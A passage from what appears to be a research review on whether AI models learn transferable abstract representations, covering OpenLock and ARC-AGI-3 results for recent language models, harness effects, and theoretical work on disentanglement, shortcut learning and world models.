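A model that solves a puzzle in both forms may therefore have learned much of the solution twice. But copying the encodings back helped, so the earlier layers must have been able to use them. At least for these simpler tasks, some of the models' trouble with images seems to come from forming a usable encoding too late.

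## Do current language and vision-language models carry structure into new environments?

In OpenLock, a model has to act to get evidence, whereas a ConceptARC puzzle presents it all at once. In April 2026, Xiang and colleagues reported how OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude-4.5-Sonnet, Google's Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 did on OpenLock. One experiment tested whether the models could work out a lock for themselves, and another tested whether knowing one lock helped them with the next.

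### Working out a single lock

In the first experiment, a model had 30 attempts to find all three solutions to one room. Its weights stayed fixed, so it could learn about the room only from its prompt. In the text version, the prompt gave every lever's position and colour, a record of each action and its result, and the number of solutions left. The reinforcement-learning agents had no such record, and people had to remember most of it. Another version replaced the descriptions of the room and of each action's effect with pictures, and the last combined text and pictures.

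The table shows the percentage of runs that found all three solutions, with the average number of attempts in brackets. Each percentage comes from about 30 runs.

| Model and schema | Text | Pictures | Text and pictures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2, common cause | 100.0 (11.8) | 38.7 (26.1) | 66.7 (22.8) |
| GPT-5.2, common effect | 66.7 (19.7) | 10.3 (29.1) | 50.0 (25.4) |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet, common cause | 67.7 (16.9) | 45.2 (22.9) | 86.7 (17.9) |
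| Claude-4.5-Sonnet, common effect | 86.7 (14.6) | 64.5 (19.8) | 93.3 (10.2) |
| Gemini-3-Flash, common cause | 100.0 (8.1) | 100.0 (10.0) | 100.0 (8.7) |
| Gemini-3-Flash, common effect | 100.0 (10.0) | 100.0 (12.3) | 100.0 (11.8) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, common cause | 96.7 (18.6) | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, common effect | 86.2 (20.1) | – | – |

The paper describes these rooms as having three working levers and four decoys. This must be a mistake, because three working levers allow only two solutions, and the paper lists three for each schema. Three solutions need four levers, as in the four-lever rooms that people faced.

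Gemini averaged 9.08 attempts with text, but this alone doesn't show that it learned how the lock works, because a solver using only the fact that grey levers matter, and never repeating a pair, would average 9.75. That solver would average 3.25 attempts for each of the three solutions, whereas Gemini took 4.75 for the first and 3.30 for the second, which leaves only about one for the third. After finding two solutions, such as (left, bottom, door) and (left, top, door), Gemini evidently used what they had in common to go straight to the last one.

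Xiang and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same figures. People needed 7.37 attempts for the first solution and 3.65 for the second, which the researchers take as a sign of sudden insight. They see Gemini's smaller drop, from 4.75 to 3.30, as gradual statistical refinement. This leaves out the third solution, where Gemini's number of attempts fell by about two-thirds. A steep early drop also depends on needing many attempts for the first solution, and Claude's drop, from 7.19 to 2.62, was much like people's.

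All three models that received only pictures did worse than they did with text. GPT-5.2 had the largest drop. Its average also rose from 15.77 attempts with text to 24.10 with text and pictures, even though the text already contained everything it needed, so its difficulty wasn't only in interpreting the room from pictures. Adding pictures to the text did not make Claude worse. Its success rate across both schemas was 77% with text and 90% with text and pictures, though the number of attempts did not change significantly.

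Xiang and colleagues compare people with the models' text results to separate reasoning from vision, but people also played from a picture. People needed 20.66 attempts on average. With pictures alone, Gemini needed about 11, roughly half as many, while Claude needed 21.37 and GPT-5.2 needed 27.55. So difficulty with pictures held back some models much more than others.

The researchers also treat the models' uneven results on the two schemas as evidence of biases from training text. GPT-5.2 and Gemini did significantly better on common cause. Claude did somewhat better on common effect, but the difference in attempts could easily be due to chance (p = .35). The 2018 experiment showed that people also find common effect harder in four-lever rooms, so this kind of unevenness doesn't distinguish an abstract representation from a shallow one.

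### Reading the solutions to another room

For the transfer experiment, Xiang and colleagues added all three solutions from another room with the same schema to the text prompt. Each solution identified the levers by position, for example the lower-left lever, then the upper-left lever, then the door. The working levers in the new room were in different places, and the colours could differ too. Both rooms had three solutions, so the locks were the same size and renaming the levers one-to-one turned one lock into the other. People had a harder transfer to make, from three working levers to four.

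The table compares the average number of attempts with and without this help. The human figures come from people who first practised on six rooms with the matching schema. The ranges are rough, calculated from the paper's t values with the baseline treated as exact.

| Learner | Baseline | Transfer | Saving | Rough 95% range of the saving |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 20.66 | 13.85 | 33.0% | 19% to 47% |
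| GPT-5.2 | 15.77 | 17.43 | −10.5% | −29% to 8% |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 15.74 | 12.92 | 17.9% | −3% to 39% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 9.08 | 7.33 | 19.3% | 7% to 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.35 | 17.32 | 10.5% | −2% to 23% |

Of the four models, only Gemini made a statistically significant saving. Claude's percentage saving was almost as large as Gemini's, but its runs varied so much that 60 were too few to establish it. GPT-5.2 is the only model whose range lies entirely below people's range.

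Xiang and colleagues put the most weight on when practice helped. People found their first solution sooner after practice, but no model improved significantly on the first solution. Gemini needed fewer attempts to find the second solution (1.13 instead of 3.30), as did DeepSeek (5.57 instead of 7.52).

Gemini averaged 1.13 attempts to find the second solution over 60 runs. The minimum is one, so it had almost no room to improve at that point. At least 52 runs must have found the second solution on the next attempt. To do this, Gemini had to choose correctly whether to keep the first lever and change the second, or do the reverse. It couldn't copy the choice from the levers in its prompt, because those weren't the levers it now needed. It had to take the pattern from the earlier solutions and apply it to the roles it had just discovered.

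That is nearly perfect transfer across a change of role assignment. It could come from a simple rule about which lever to hold fixed, but the 2018 results for people are also compatible with such a rule.

### Is the difference from people qualitative?

Xiang and colleagues conclude that models can't use a schema in a new room until they have connected it to that room by finding a solution there. They call human transfer prospective and model transfer retrospective. They consider the gap "qualitative", not a matter of scale or data.

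The timing of Gemini's improvement is weak support for this. An ideal solver needs about two attempts to find a first solution, whether or not it knows in advance which of the two schemas to expect. The schema is most useful after the first solution has revealed some of the roles, which is when Gemini used it.

However, Gemini had room to improve. Its first solution took 4.75 attempts without help and at most 5.20 with help, since the other two solutions must have taken at least 2.13 attempts together. A schema could have helped it interpret failed pushes. If a grey lever doesn't move at the start of an attempt, it can't be the first lever in a common-cause room and must be the last in a common-effect room. Either Gemini didn't draw such conclusions from the solutions, or they didn't reduce the number of attempts it needed.

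The solutions may have been a poor way to teach this. They listed only successful sequences, so they included no failed attempts to move a lever. People had pushed many locked levers over six rooms and had learned to ignore the white ones. The list of positions taught the models nothing about colour, but it gave them complete solutions that people had to find for themselves. Practising and reading differ in so many ways that the comparison can't isolate how each learner represents the lock.

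Xiang and colleagues gave the models only solutions from rooms with the matching schema. A fairer design would give some models solutions from a room with the wrong schema. In 2018, the best evidence that people had carried over a schema came from comparing matching and mismatched practice. If mismatched solutions made Gemini slower to find its second solution, we could be more confident that it uses the schema and doesn't merely benefit from seeing worked examples.

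Their claim about scale and data has even less support, since they did not vary either. They tested four very different finished products from four companies. They also acknowledge that the delay could partly reflect how models learn from examples in a prompt, rather than a special need to connect a schema to its surroundings.

GPT-5.2's failure is more damaging. It could solve every common-cause room with text, and its prompt contained the answers to a matching room, but those answers didn't help. It may have encoded the structure but not used it when choosing actions. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports such a gap in a simpler setting, where language models answer yes-or-no questions about what causes what. In the paper, a linear probe trained on one set of causal questions could read the direction of causation from a model's activations on another set. Its accuracy was 84% and 91% on two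 kinds of question, far better than the model's own answers. The probe worked only in later layers, though, and those figures are for the best layer. Its success also doesn't show that a model could use the direction of causation to explore a room.

The transfer experiment took place entirely in text. A new colour was a new word in the prompt, and the model never had to recognize a familiar lock in an unfamiliar picture. The experiment therefore tests role assignment and provides very little evidence about how models handle changes in appearance. There also seem to be no published OpenLock results for newer models, so the claim of a fundamental limitation is based on models that their developers have since replaced.

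### Games without instructions

Newer models have faced other unfamiliar environments. The best known is *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026), a collection of turn-based games made by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of tests of abstract reasoning. At each turn, the model receives a 64 by 64 grid of cells in 16 colours and a list of legal actions. It is not told which cells form an object, what the actions do or how to win.

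Scores depend on efficiency as well as success. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for a completed level is

(human actions / model actions)²

with a maximum of 1. A model that needs twice as many actions as the human reference scores 25% on that level. The organisers planned to stop models at five times the human number, where the score would be 4%. An average below 1% therefore suggests that a model completed very few levels at all, rather than completing many of them slowly.

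People solved all 135 games in ARC Prize's interactive reasoning benchmark without instructions. When the benchmark was released in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, as Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had raised the record to 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 had then raised it to 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% under the same standard conditions.

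Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, the Provider Adapter. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it receives at each turn. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed. The lower score, from the Standard harness, is better for comparing companies' models because all of them can play under the same conditions.

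Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness at its highest reasoning setting, but 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning turned off. It apparently did worse with the Standard harness largely because it lacked a good record of what it had already worked out. OpenAI reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 38.3% in the company's own tests with retained reasoning, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

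Memory had already helped much weaker models. *VisEscape* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested models in 20 illustrated escape rooms, where they had to find clues, keys and codes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet escaped in about 6% of runs and Gemini 1.5 Pro in none, compared with 82.5% for people. When the researchers added organized memory and a step for forming and checking hypotheses, Claude escaped in 21.7% of runs and Gemini in 25%. As with the OpenLock agents, the low scores had partly reflected how much the models could keep track of.

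Astra's results are strong evidence that a current model can learn unfamiliar rules by acting. With the adapter and the highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

The games also require some transfer, because each has several levels and a model has to carry rules from one to the next while the layout changes and new rules may appear. People remember what they learned on earlier levels, so a model that started from scratch on each level would probably need more actions than they did. But each game keeps its general look throughout, so a model doesn't have to apply what it learned about a blue block to a green triangle that behaves the same way.

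Newer models have appeared, including GPT-6.2 Astra, which the programmer Simon Willison mentions on his blog, but none seems to have a published ARC-AGI-3 score yet.

### When a new game looks like an old one

Earlier models sometimes applied the wrong rules to a game because of how it looked. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize examined 160 recorded games by the two models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the benchmark. The models repeatedly mistook new games for familiar ones, such as Tetris, Frogger or Pong, and wasted actions testing rules that did not apply. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a game about combining keys as Breakout.

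This is negative transfer caused by appearance. The models had learned the rules of many games, but a local resemblance led them to apply the wrong ones. People had a similar problem in Dubey and colleagues' redrawn game when spikes looked like ice cream, but most recovered within minutes, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 rarely did.

The recordings also include successes that reinforced a wrong theory of the game. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions under the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. That level could be completed despite the error. The next level required matching shapes and pushing objects, but the model kept building on its mistaken theory and never recovered. A score for the first level alone would have wrongly suggested that the model had learned the mechanism.

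These diagnoses depend partly on the models' written reasoning, which may not have determined their actions. ARC Prize used other AI systems to find the patterns, which people then checked, and the analysis of GPT-5.5 comes from a separate mode that produced more explanation than the scored runs. But the actions fit the diagnoses, since the models kept trying moves that made sense only in the game they had confused with the new one.

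Knowledge of familiar games can help too. The Decoder describes tests by Guanghan Ning, who keeps a private set of interactive puzzle games called Witness. Claude Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, so it evidently recognized some of them very quickly. But it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way, and its overall gain on Witness was much smaller than its gain on ARC-AGI-3.

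Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from particular kinds of games. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles without using the hidden ones. The same applies to later models. Their success would still be meaningful, since agents such as AdA also learned to explore by practising on many related tasks. But ARC-AGI-3 would then be a test of new games from a partly familiar family, not of environments unlike anything in training.

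### Rules written down outside the network

Some developers have models write the rules of each game as a program. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe one such system, Schema, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The model first decides which parts of the grid are objects and which of their properties to track. It then writes a program that predicts how each action will change the objects, checks the program against the recorded moves and uses it to plan.

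On the benchmark's public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% by itself and 95.35% with Schema. Zeng and colleagues reached about 99% with two Claude models. These results are self-reported, and the researchers reran low-scoring games at a stronger setting or with a stronger model and kept the higher score. Still, the weights were the same with and without Schema, so the gain came from how the model organized its observations and plans.

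ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists several other systems that build and test executable models of a game, with scores of up to 100% on the public games. Most of these scores are also self-reported. A harness can itself contain knowledge about a game. The Decoder reports that, with the same hand-designed harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game but 0% on an unfamiliar one. In that case, the structure that mattered was largely in the harness and didn't transfer.

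Schema's two steps closely match the two parts of a block MDP. One part of the program turns a picture into a state, like the decoder d, and the other predicts the next state, like the hidden rule P. If only the game's appearance changed, the language model could in principle keep the second part and rewrite the first. Guntupalli and colleagues' model did much the same when it kept its transition table and learned new labels. A score on the original games doesn't show whether a language model would do this or start a new program.

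Astra produces something similar without a special harness. Its notes record objects, coordinates, rules and planned moves in a compact notation that it makes up for each game. In one game, it wrote a short line of symbols that listed, in order, three changes to make to two mechanisms.

Notes and programs make it harder to tell from successful transfer whether a network has learned an abstract representation, because they store the mechanism outside the network's activations. A model could reuse a written rule after a game's graphics changed even if its activations before and after had little in common, though it would still need to understand the rule and recognize what the symbols now referred to.

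### Testing knowledge of the rules directly

A player can finish a level with a wrong theory, as Opus 4.7 did. AutumnBench, a set of small interactive worlds, reduces this problem by testing learners on a world after they have explored it. According to *MIT researchers expose major gaps in AI world understanding*, an article on the trade news site PPC Land, learners must fill in a hidden part of an observation, plan a route to a given state, or notice when the world's rules have changed.

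People were nearly perfect at filling in hidden observations and consistently succeeded at planning. The models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed the planning task in most worlds and scored zero on hidden observations in some. These models are older than the ones that did well on ARC-AGI-3, so their results are weak evidence about what Astra would do.

AutumnBench's change-detection task is especially relevant to mechanisms because the learner has to notice the change itself. An agent judged only by reward could ignore the rewiring that lets either lever unlock the door in the two-lever room. AutumnBench's tasks test whether a learner knows the rules of one world and can tell when they no longer hold, which is a different problem from recognizing the old rules in a world with new colours and shapes.

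SIMA 2 is an agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini models to follow instructions in 3D video games, including games it hadn't trained on. A new commercial game usually differs from the training games in its graphics, its controls and many of its rules, but some tasks stay the same, such as gathering wood or opening a container. Success in such a game is therefore closer to everyday transfer than success in OpenLock is, but it is hard to tell what transferred. The agent might have reused something it learned in another game or relied on what Gemini already knew about wood and containers.

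Researchers could isolate transfer across appearance by redrawing the objects and colours of a game that a model has learned, while keeping the rules the same. They could then compare its performance on the redrawn game with that of a model that has no experience of the game and one that has learned a different game of similar difficulty. If the first model did better than both, general practice could not explain the difference.

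This test is harder to apply to strong models. If a model can learn most games from scratch in fewer actions than a person needs, earlier experience can save it only a few actions. The same is true of the ideal OpenLock solver, which saves only an eighth of an attempt by knowing the schema in advance. Researchers would need games whose rules take many actions to discover but few to use, so that a model that recognized the old mechanism would need far fewer actions than one that quickly learned it again.

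## Are there general reasons why training should or should not produce abstract representations?

A particular network may fail to transfer because of its size, its memory or its training data. Some researchers have therefore looked for general reasons why training should or should not produce abstract representations. A few of their arguments are theorems, which hold for any learner that meets the assumptions. Others are based on how gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes a network's weights.

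### Two descriptions of the same pictures

Suppose a set of pictures shows a ball that varies only in size and brightness. Let z₁ be the size and z₂ the brightness, each measured in standard deviations from its average, and let the two be independent and normally distributed. Two other numbers describe the same pictures equally well:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

On a plot of size against brightness, this amounts to turning the axes by 45 degrees.

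| Picture | Size z₁ | Brightness z₂ | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Average ball | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Larger ball | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Brighter ball | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Larger and brighter ball | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

The probability of a picture depends only on its distance from the centre of the plot, and turning the axes doesn't change that distance. So u₁ and u₂ are also independent and normally distributed, and both descriptions produce the same pictures in the same proportions. A learner therefore can't identify the true description from the pictures alone. This matters for transfer because stronger lighting changes z₂ alone but changes both u₁ and u₂, so an agent whose actions depend on u₁ would react to new lighting as if the ball had grown.

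Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this problem is general. Any two or more independent factors with a probability density can be replaced by infinitely many alternative sets, in which every new factor depends on every original one, without changing the distribution of the observations. An encoding that separates the factors in one set must mix those in another. A method that receives only observations therefore cannot guarantee that it finds the true factors unless it makes further assumptions about both the model and the data.

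They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images, using six methods designed to separate factors. The random starting weights and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they couldn't pick out the good models without knowing the true factors.

The theorem applies only to learners without labels or rewards. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) concedes that the theorem ignores any structure real data may have, and that some models may naturally learn the true factors. An agent that can act also gets evidence from the effects of its actions. If it dims the light and sees u₁ and u₂ change together, it has a reason to treat brightness as a single factor, provided it assumes that one action usually changes few things.

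Finding the wrong factors may also do little harm, because a later layer can recover the ball's size from u₁ and u₂ with a weighted sum, (u₁ − u₂)/√2. With some other descriptions, no weighted sum can do this. For example, if we turn each point around the centre by an angle that grows with its distance from the centre, the distribution again stays the same, but the plot twists into a spiral.

### Cues that are easy to learn

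Even when the training data favour the mechanism, a network may learn something else first. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, describe a common hypothesis, called shortcut learning, that networks rely on statistical relationships that happen to hold in their training data. The argument's premises are that training data usually contain several cues that predict the right answer, that gradient descent relies most on whichever cue reduces the error fastest, and that this cue is seldom the mechanism. If so, a trained network will fail when that cue and the mechanism give different answers.

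Gradient descent can make a network rely more on one signal than another merely because that signal is larger. In the earlier network with a paddle and a cloud, the cloud moved exactly as far as the ball, and training gave the two equal weight. If the cloud moves three times as far, its weight grows three times as fast as the ball's, and training ends with a weight of 0.1 on the ball and 0.3 on the cloud. The cloud then accounts for 90% of the paddle's movement.

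But gradient descent will learn the mechanism if that is the easiest thing to learn, since it doesn't favor shortcuts as such. We can only find out how often this is the case through experiments.

Schott and colleagues tested whether networks learn how each property of an object affects its picture. For example, a network might train on small and medium-sized shapes and then have to report the size of large ones. They trained more than 2,000 models with 17 approaches, some of them pretrained on large image collections. The pictures showed flat shapes, shapes in a simulated room, real objects on a robot's finger, and computer-generated faces.

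Accuracy generally dropped when a property took a value absent from training. For an unusually large object, networks tended to report a size within the training range. On three of the four sets of pictures, the models' answers for such values correlated strongly with each other and negatively with the truth. In the simulated room, however, most networks handled intermediate values and new combinations. Schott and colleagues suggest that this was because everything there had a fixed place in the picture, so a network could read off a colour from one spot.

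These results are weaker evidence against abstract representations than they may seem. When only one property was unfamiliar, the networks still predicted the others about as well as before, on average. An agent that needed only an object's position might therefore still work when the object's size is unfamiliar. When Schott and colleagues supplied an encoding that already separated the properties correctly, a readout trained on the familiar values was almost perfect on the unfamiliar ones, so the networks' difficulty was in forming such an encoding.

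### Balls that change direction or shape

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on physical laws in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*. They trained video generators on videos of simulated balls rolling, colliding or falling. Each generator received the first three frames of a video and had to continue it.

The best video generator's velocity error was 0.012 for a ball rolling at a speed within the training range, close to the measurement error of 0.010. A generator of the same size, trained on the same three million videos, had an error of 0.427 when the ball's size or speed was outside the training range. More training data did not steadily reduce this error. A smaller generator's error was 0.433 after 30,000 videos, 0.328 after 300,000 and 0.358 after three million.

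The mistakes suggest that the generators were copying similar training videos. In one test, a generator was trained only on fast balls, moving in either direction. Given a slow ball rolling right, it sometimes reversed the ball's direction, as if it had matched the slow ball with a video of a ball going left. In another test, a generator was trained on red balls and blue squares. In all 1,400 test cases, it turned blue balls into squares and red squares into balls, even though the opening frames clearly showed the shape.

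Kang and colleagues concluded from tests of this kind that the generators matched videos by colour first, then size, then velocity, and then shape. This order is unhelpful for transfer, because colour is often the first thing to change when an environment looks different, while velocity is part of the state that the mechanism acts on.

More varied training did help with new combinations of familiar things. In a harder simulation, each video contained four of eight kinds of object, giving 70 possible combinations. People judged 67% of the videos of new combinations physically implausible when the generator had trained on six combinations, and 10% when it had trained on 60. Generators also did well at speeds between those in the training data when the gap was small.

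Kang and colleagues trained their generators on simple simulations, and they point out that people also find it hard to derive exact laws. But *World Models* (2026), a survey, reports a similar result for current video generators, which follow regularities that correlate with physics but don't enforce physical laws. The survey leaves open whether watching videos could ever be enough to learn those laws, or whether a learner has to act.

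### From orbits to forces

Extrapolating beyond the training range is a hard test of whether a network has learned a mechanism. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used an easier test, which kept to familiar kinds of data and checked whether a network that had mastered one task would use the mechanism behind it to learn another.

They trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions for new systems were almost perfect. Newton's law says that the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to

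m₁ × m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers fine-tuned the network on examples of these forces and asked it for the rest. For our own solar system, it received 1% of the true forces and predicted the others badly. After fine-tuning on 10,000 systems, they used a program to search for a formula that fitted the network's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were wrong. The same search found Newton's law when it worked from a model that had been told the true masses, positions and velocities.

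Vafa and colleagues infer that the network used different makeshift rules for different samples. But it may not have used such rules at all, since the search has to return some formula, and the five formulas could simply be fits to poor predictions. The force task also required the planet's mass, which barely affects its orbit when the sun is far heavier, so encoding it would hardly have improved the network's orbit predictions. But this can't explain the whole failure, because three of the five formulas leave out distance, which the network could have worked out from the positions in its input.

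The researchers ran a broader version of the test on the board game Othello. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, so a network that represents the board should treat those sequences alike. They trained five kinds of network to predict the next move in 20 million games, and about 90% of the networks' top predictions were legal. Then they attached arbitrary labels to boards, fine-tuned each network on a few examples, and checked whether it gave the same label to sequences that ended in the same board.

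The trained transformer scored 0.70 and an untrained one scored 0.71, where 1 is perfect. Training on games improved this score for the other four networks, but made all five worse at giving different labels to different boards. The trained networks seem to have grouped boards by which moves were legal next. A network fine-tuned to reconstruct the whole board often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves right.

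The transformer also did worst on a simpler task, keeping track of a position on a line. A recurrent network has to carry the position forward from step to step, but a transformer can work out its answer afresh from the whole sequence, so it may be less likely to store the position in a reusable form. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) tries to explain the orbit network's failure by its inductive biases, the kinds of solution a network tends towards when the data allow several. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier network that did recover the law of gravity from orbits, but its designers had built in Newton's laws of motion.

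### Many tasks over the same inputs

Johnston and Fusi give a reason to expect training to produce abstract representations. If a network has to perform many tasks on the same inputs, and the answers all depend in simple ways on the same few factors, then an encoding that represents those factors explicitly will be useful for every task. Gradient descent should strengthen that encoding, because doing so reduces the error on all the tasks.

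In the simulations described earlier, each task was to say on which side of a random flat boundary a stimulus lay, so its answer was the sign of

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₃ + a₄x₄ + a₅x₅

where the x's are the five factors behind the stimulus and the a's are random numbers that differ from task to task. With a single task, the network's activations collapsed onto one line that separated the two answers, and most other information about the stimulus disappeared. Each further task preserved another combination of factors, until there were about as many tasks as factors. Beyond that point, a new task could largely reuse what was already there.

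To measure abstraction, they trained a linear decoder on half of the stimuli and tested it on the rest. The decoder predicted either which of two categories a stimulus belonged to or, in a stricter version, the value of a factor. The table shows how many tasks the network had to learn before the decoder exceeded 90% accuracy on categories and an r² of 0.8 on values, where 1 is perfect.

| Training tasks | Tasks needed for categories | Tasks needed for values |
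|---|---:|---:|
| Standard tasks | 8 | 9 |
| One answer much more common than the other | 9 | 9 |
| Each task applies to only some of the stimuli | 14 | 14 |
| Each example gives the answer to only one task | 11 | 14 |

The kind of task mattered more than these complications. The researchers also made grid tasks, in which they divided the range of stimuli into a grid and gave each cell a random answer, so the answers to one task were almost unrelated to the answers to another. Networks trained only on grid tasks did not recover the factors. But networks that learned 15 standard tasks kept a strongly abstract encoding even when they also had to learn 45 grid tasks.

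This is compatible with Locatello and colleagues' theorem, which applies to learners without labels, because the correct answers are labels. The test is also less strict than recovering each true factor separately. An encoding like u₁ and u₂ would pass because a linear decoder can undo a rotation of the axes, but the spiral would fail.

The experiment's main limit is that the network had trained on both halves of the stimuli, and only the decoder was restricted to one half. Schott and colleagues' networks, by contrast, failed on values that were absent from their training data. In terms of the two-lever room, Johnston and Fusi's result suggests that a network already trained on grey and green levers could learn something new about grey levers and apply it to green ones. It doesn't suggest that a network could use a green lever correctly without having encountered one before. The stimuli were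 also still, so the network never had to learn what an action does.

### Agents that can reach many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem about actions in *General agents contain world models*. By a world model, they mean an approximation of the transition rule P(s'|s, a). The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, its rules never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
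- The agent always sees the full state.
- The agent can receive any goal made of up to n steps in sequence, as well as a choice between several such goals.
- For each of these goals, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

It follows that anyone who can observe how the agent responds to different goals can reconstruct each transition probability P with an error of at most

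√[2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The proof uses the agent's choices between two goals. Suppose a stiff lever moves on 70% of pushes and springs back after each one. We ask the agent to push it ten times and to aim for either at most k successes or more than k, and its first action shows which goal it has chosen. The probability of more than six successes is 65%, and the probability of at most seven is 62%, so a good agent chooses "more than k" when k is 6 and "at most k" when k is 7. From this switch, we can infer that the lever moves about two-thirds of the time.

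Longer goals allow more accurate estimates. With δ = 0.1, the formula limits the error for this lever to 0.07 if the agent can handle goals of 101 steps, and to 0.007 for goals of 10,001 steps. If the outcome of every action is certain, as in the two-lever room, the limit is zero.

Richens and colleagues showed that an agent can be perfect at achieving single-step goals without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities. The agent needs a world model only when it has to reach goals that take several steps.

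*World Models in Pieces* (2026) objects that general agents don't perform equally well on all goals, and proposes guarantees for individual transitions. Richens and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. Their proof needs only a small set of goals, and in a simulated environment with 20 states they recovered an accurate model on average from agents that failed completely at some goals. They left environments with hidden states to later work. OpenLock is one of these, because a lever's role is hidden until the agent pushes it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to such environments.

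The theorem assumes a capable agent, so it doesn't show whether training will produce one. The OpenLock agents' only aim was to open the door in every possible way, and the theorem doesn't imply that they had to learn more than that.

It also doesn't imply an abstract representation. An agent could meet every assumption with a separate set of instructions for each picture. We could reconstruct the rules of the grey room and the green room from its choices, and the two sets of rules would match, even though the agent treated the rooms as unrelated. Drawing on an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. An agent can plan well if it knows how two variables usually change together, but if something interferes with them, it may need to know which one causes the other.

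### Do large networks converge?

Another reason for optimism is that different networks seem to arrive at similar encodings. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reports that as vision models and language models get larger, their encodings become more alike in which items are close together and which are far apart. The networks differ in design and in the kind of data they train on, but their data come from the same world, so the paper suggests that training drives networks towards a shared statistical model of reality. If pictures and sentences lead to similar encodings, a change in appearance alone ought to be a minor obstacle to transfer.

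Researchers often measure how similar two networks' encodings are by checking whether the same items are close together in both. They give one network a set of pictures and the other the matching captions, list each item's nearest neighbours in each network's activations, and count how many neighbours the two lists share. They can also compare the distances between all pairs of items, which tests whether the encodings have the same overall layout.

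Gröger and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that scores for how similar two networks' representations are can rise with model size for reasons unrelated to convergence. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers each give 2,304. If all the scores were independent random noise, the best would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average for the smaller networks and 3.5 for the larger ones.

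To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items to measure how much similarity arises by chance. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the correction largely removed the trend in overall layout, while agreement about neighbours still grew with model size. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting the best score over all layers can itself remove a trend, so they consider convergence in overall layout an open question.

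Researchers also disagree about what the networks are converging on. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" but sees no consensus about the target. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the similarity between networks may partly reflect accidental correlations they share. Schott and colleagues' results show that this is possible, since their models made closely matching but wrong predictions about unfamiliar objects.

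Similarity between two networks is only indirect evidence about transfer. Transfer depends on whether a single network encodes the old and new appearances similarly, and does so early enough for its later layers to use the similarity. In the vision-language models that Nikankin and colleagues examined, the representations of pictures and text mostly became similar too late for that.

### Where the arguments conflict

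Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in training data. Kang and colleagues' generators failed with speeds outside the training range but did well with new combinations once they had trained on enough other combinations. Johnston and Fusi's networks had trained on the whole range of inputs. Optimists and pessimists can therefore agree that networks organize familiar material well but extrapolate badly.

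The orbit network didn't use Newton's law on the new task, even though it had trained on 10 million solar systems and the task used similar ones, so more data of the same kind would not have helped. Whether this contradicts Johnston and Fusi depends on what counts as a task. If predicting the next position is one task, their simulations suggest that the network would learn an encoding suited to that task and little else. If each planet and each moment counts as another task on the same hidden state, the network had trained on a great many tasks, and its failure is a serious problem for their view.

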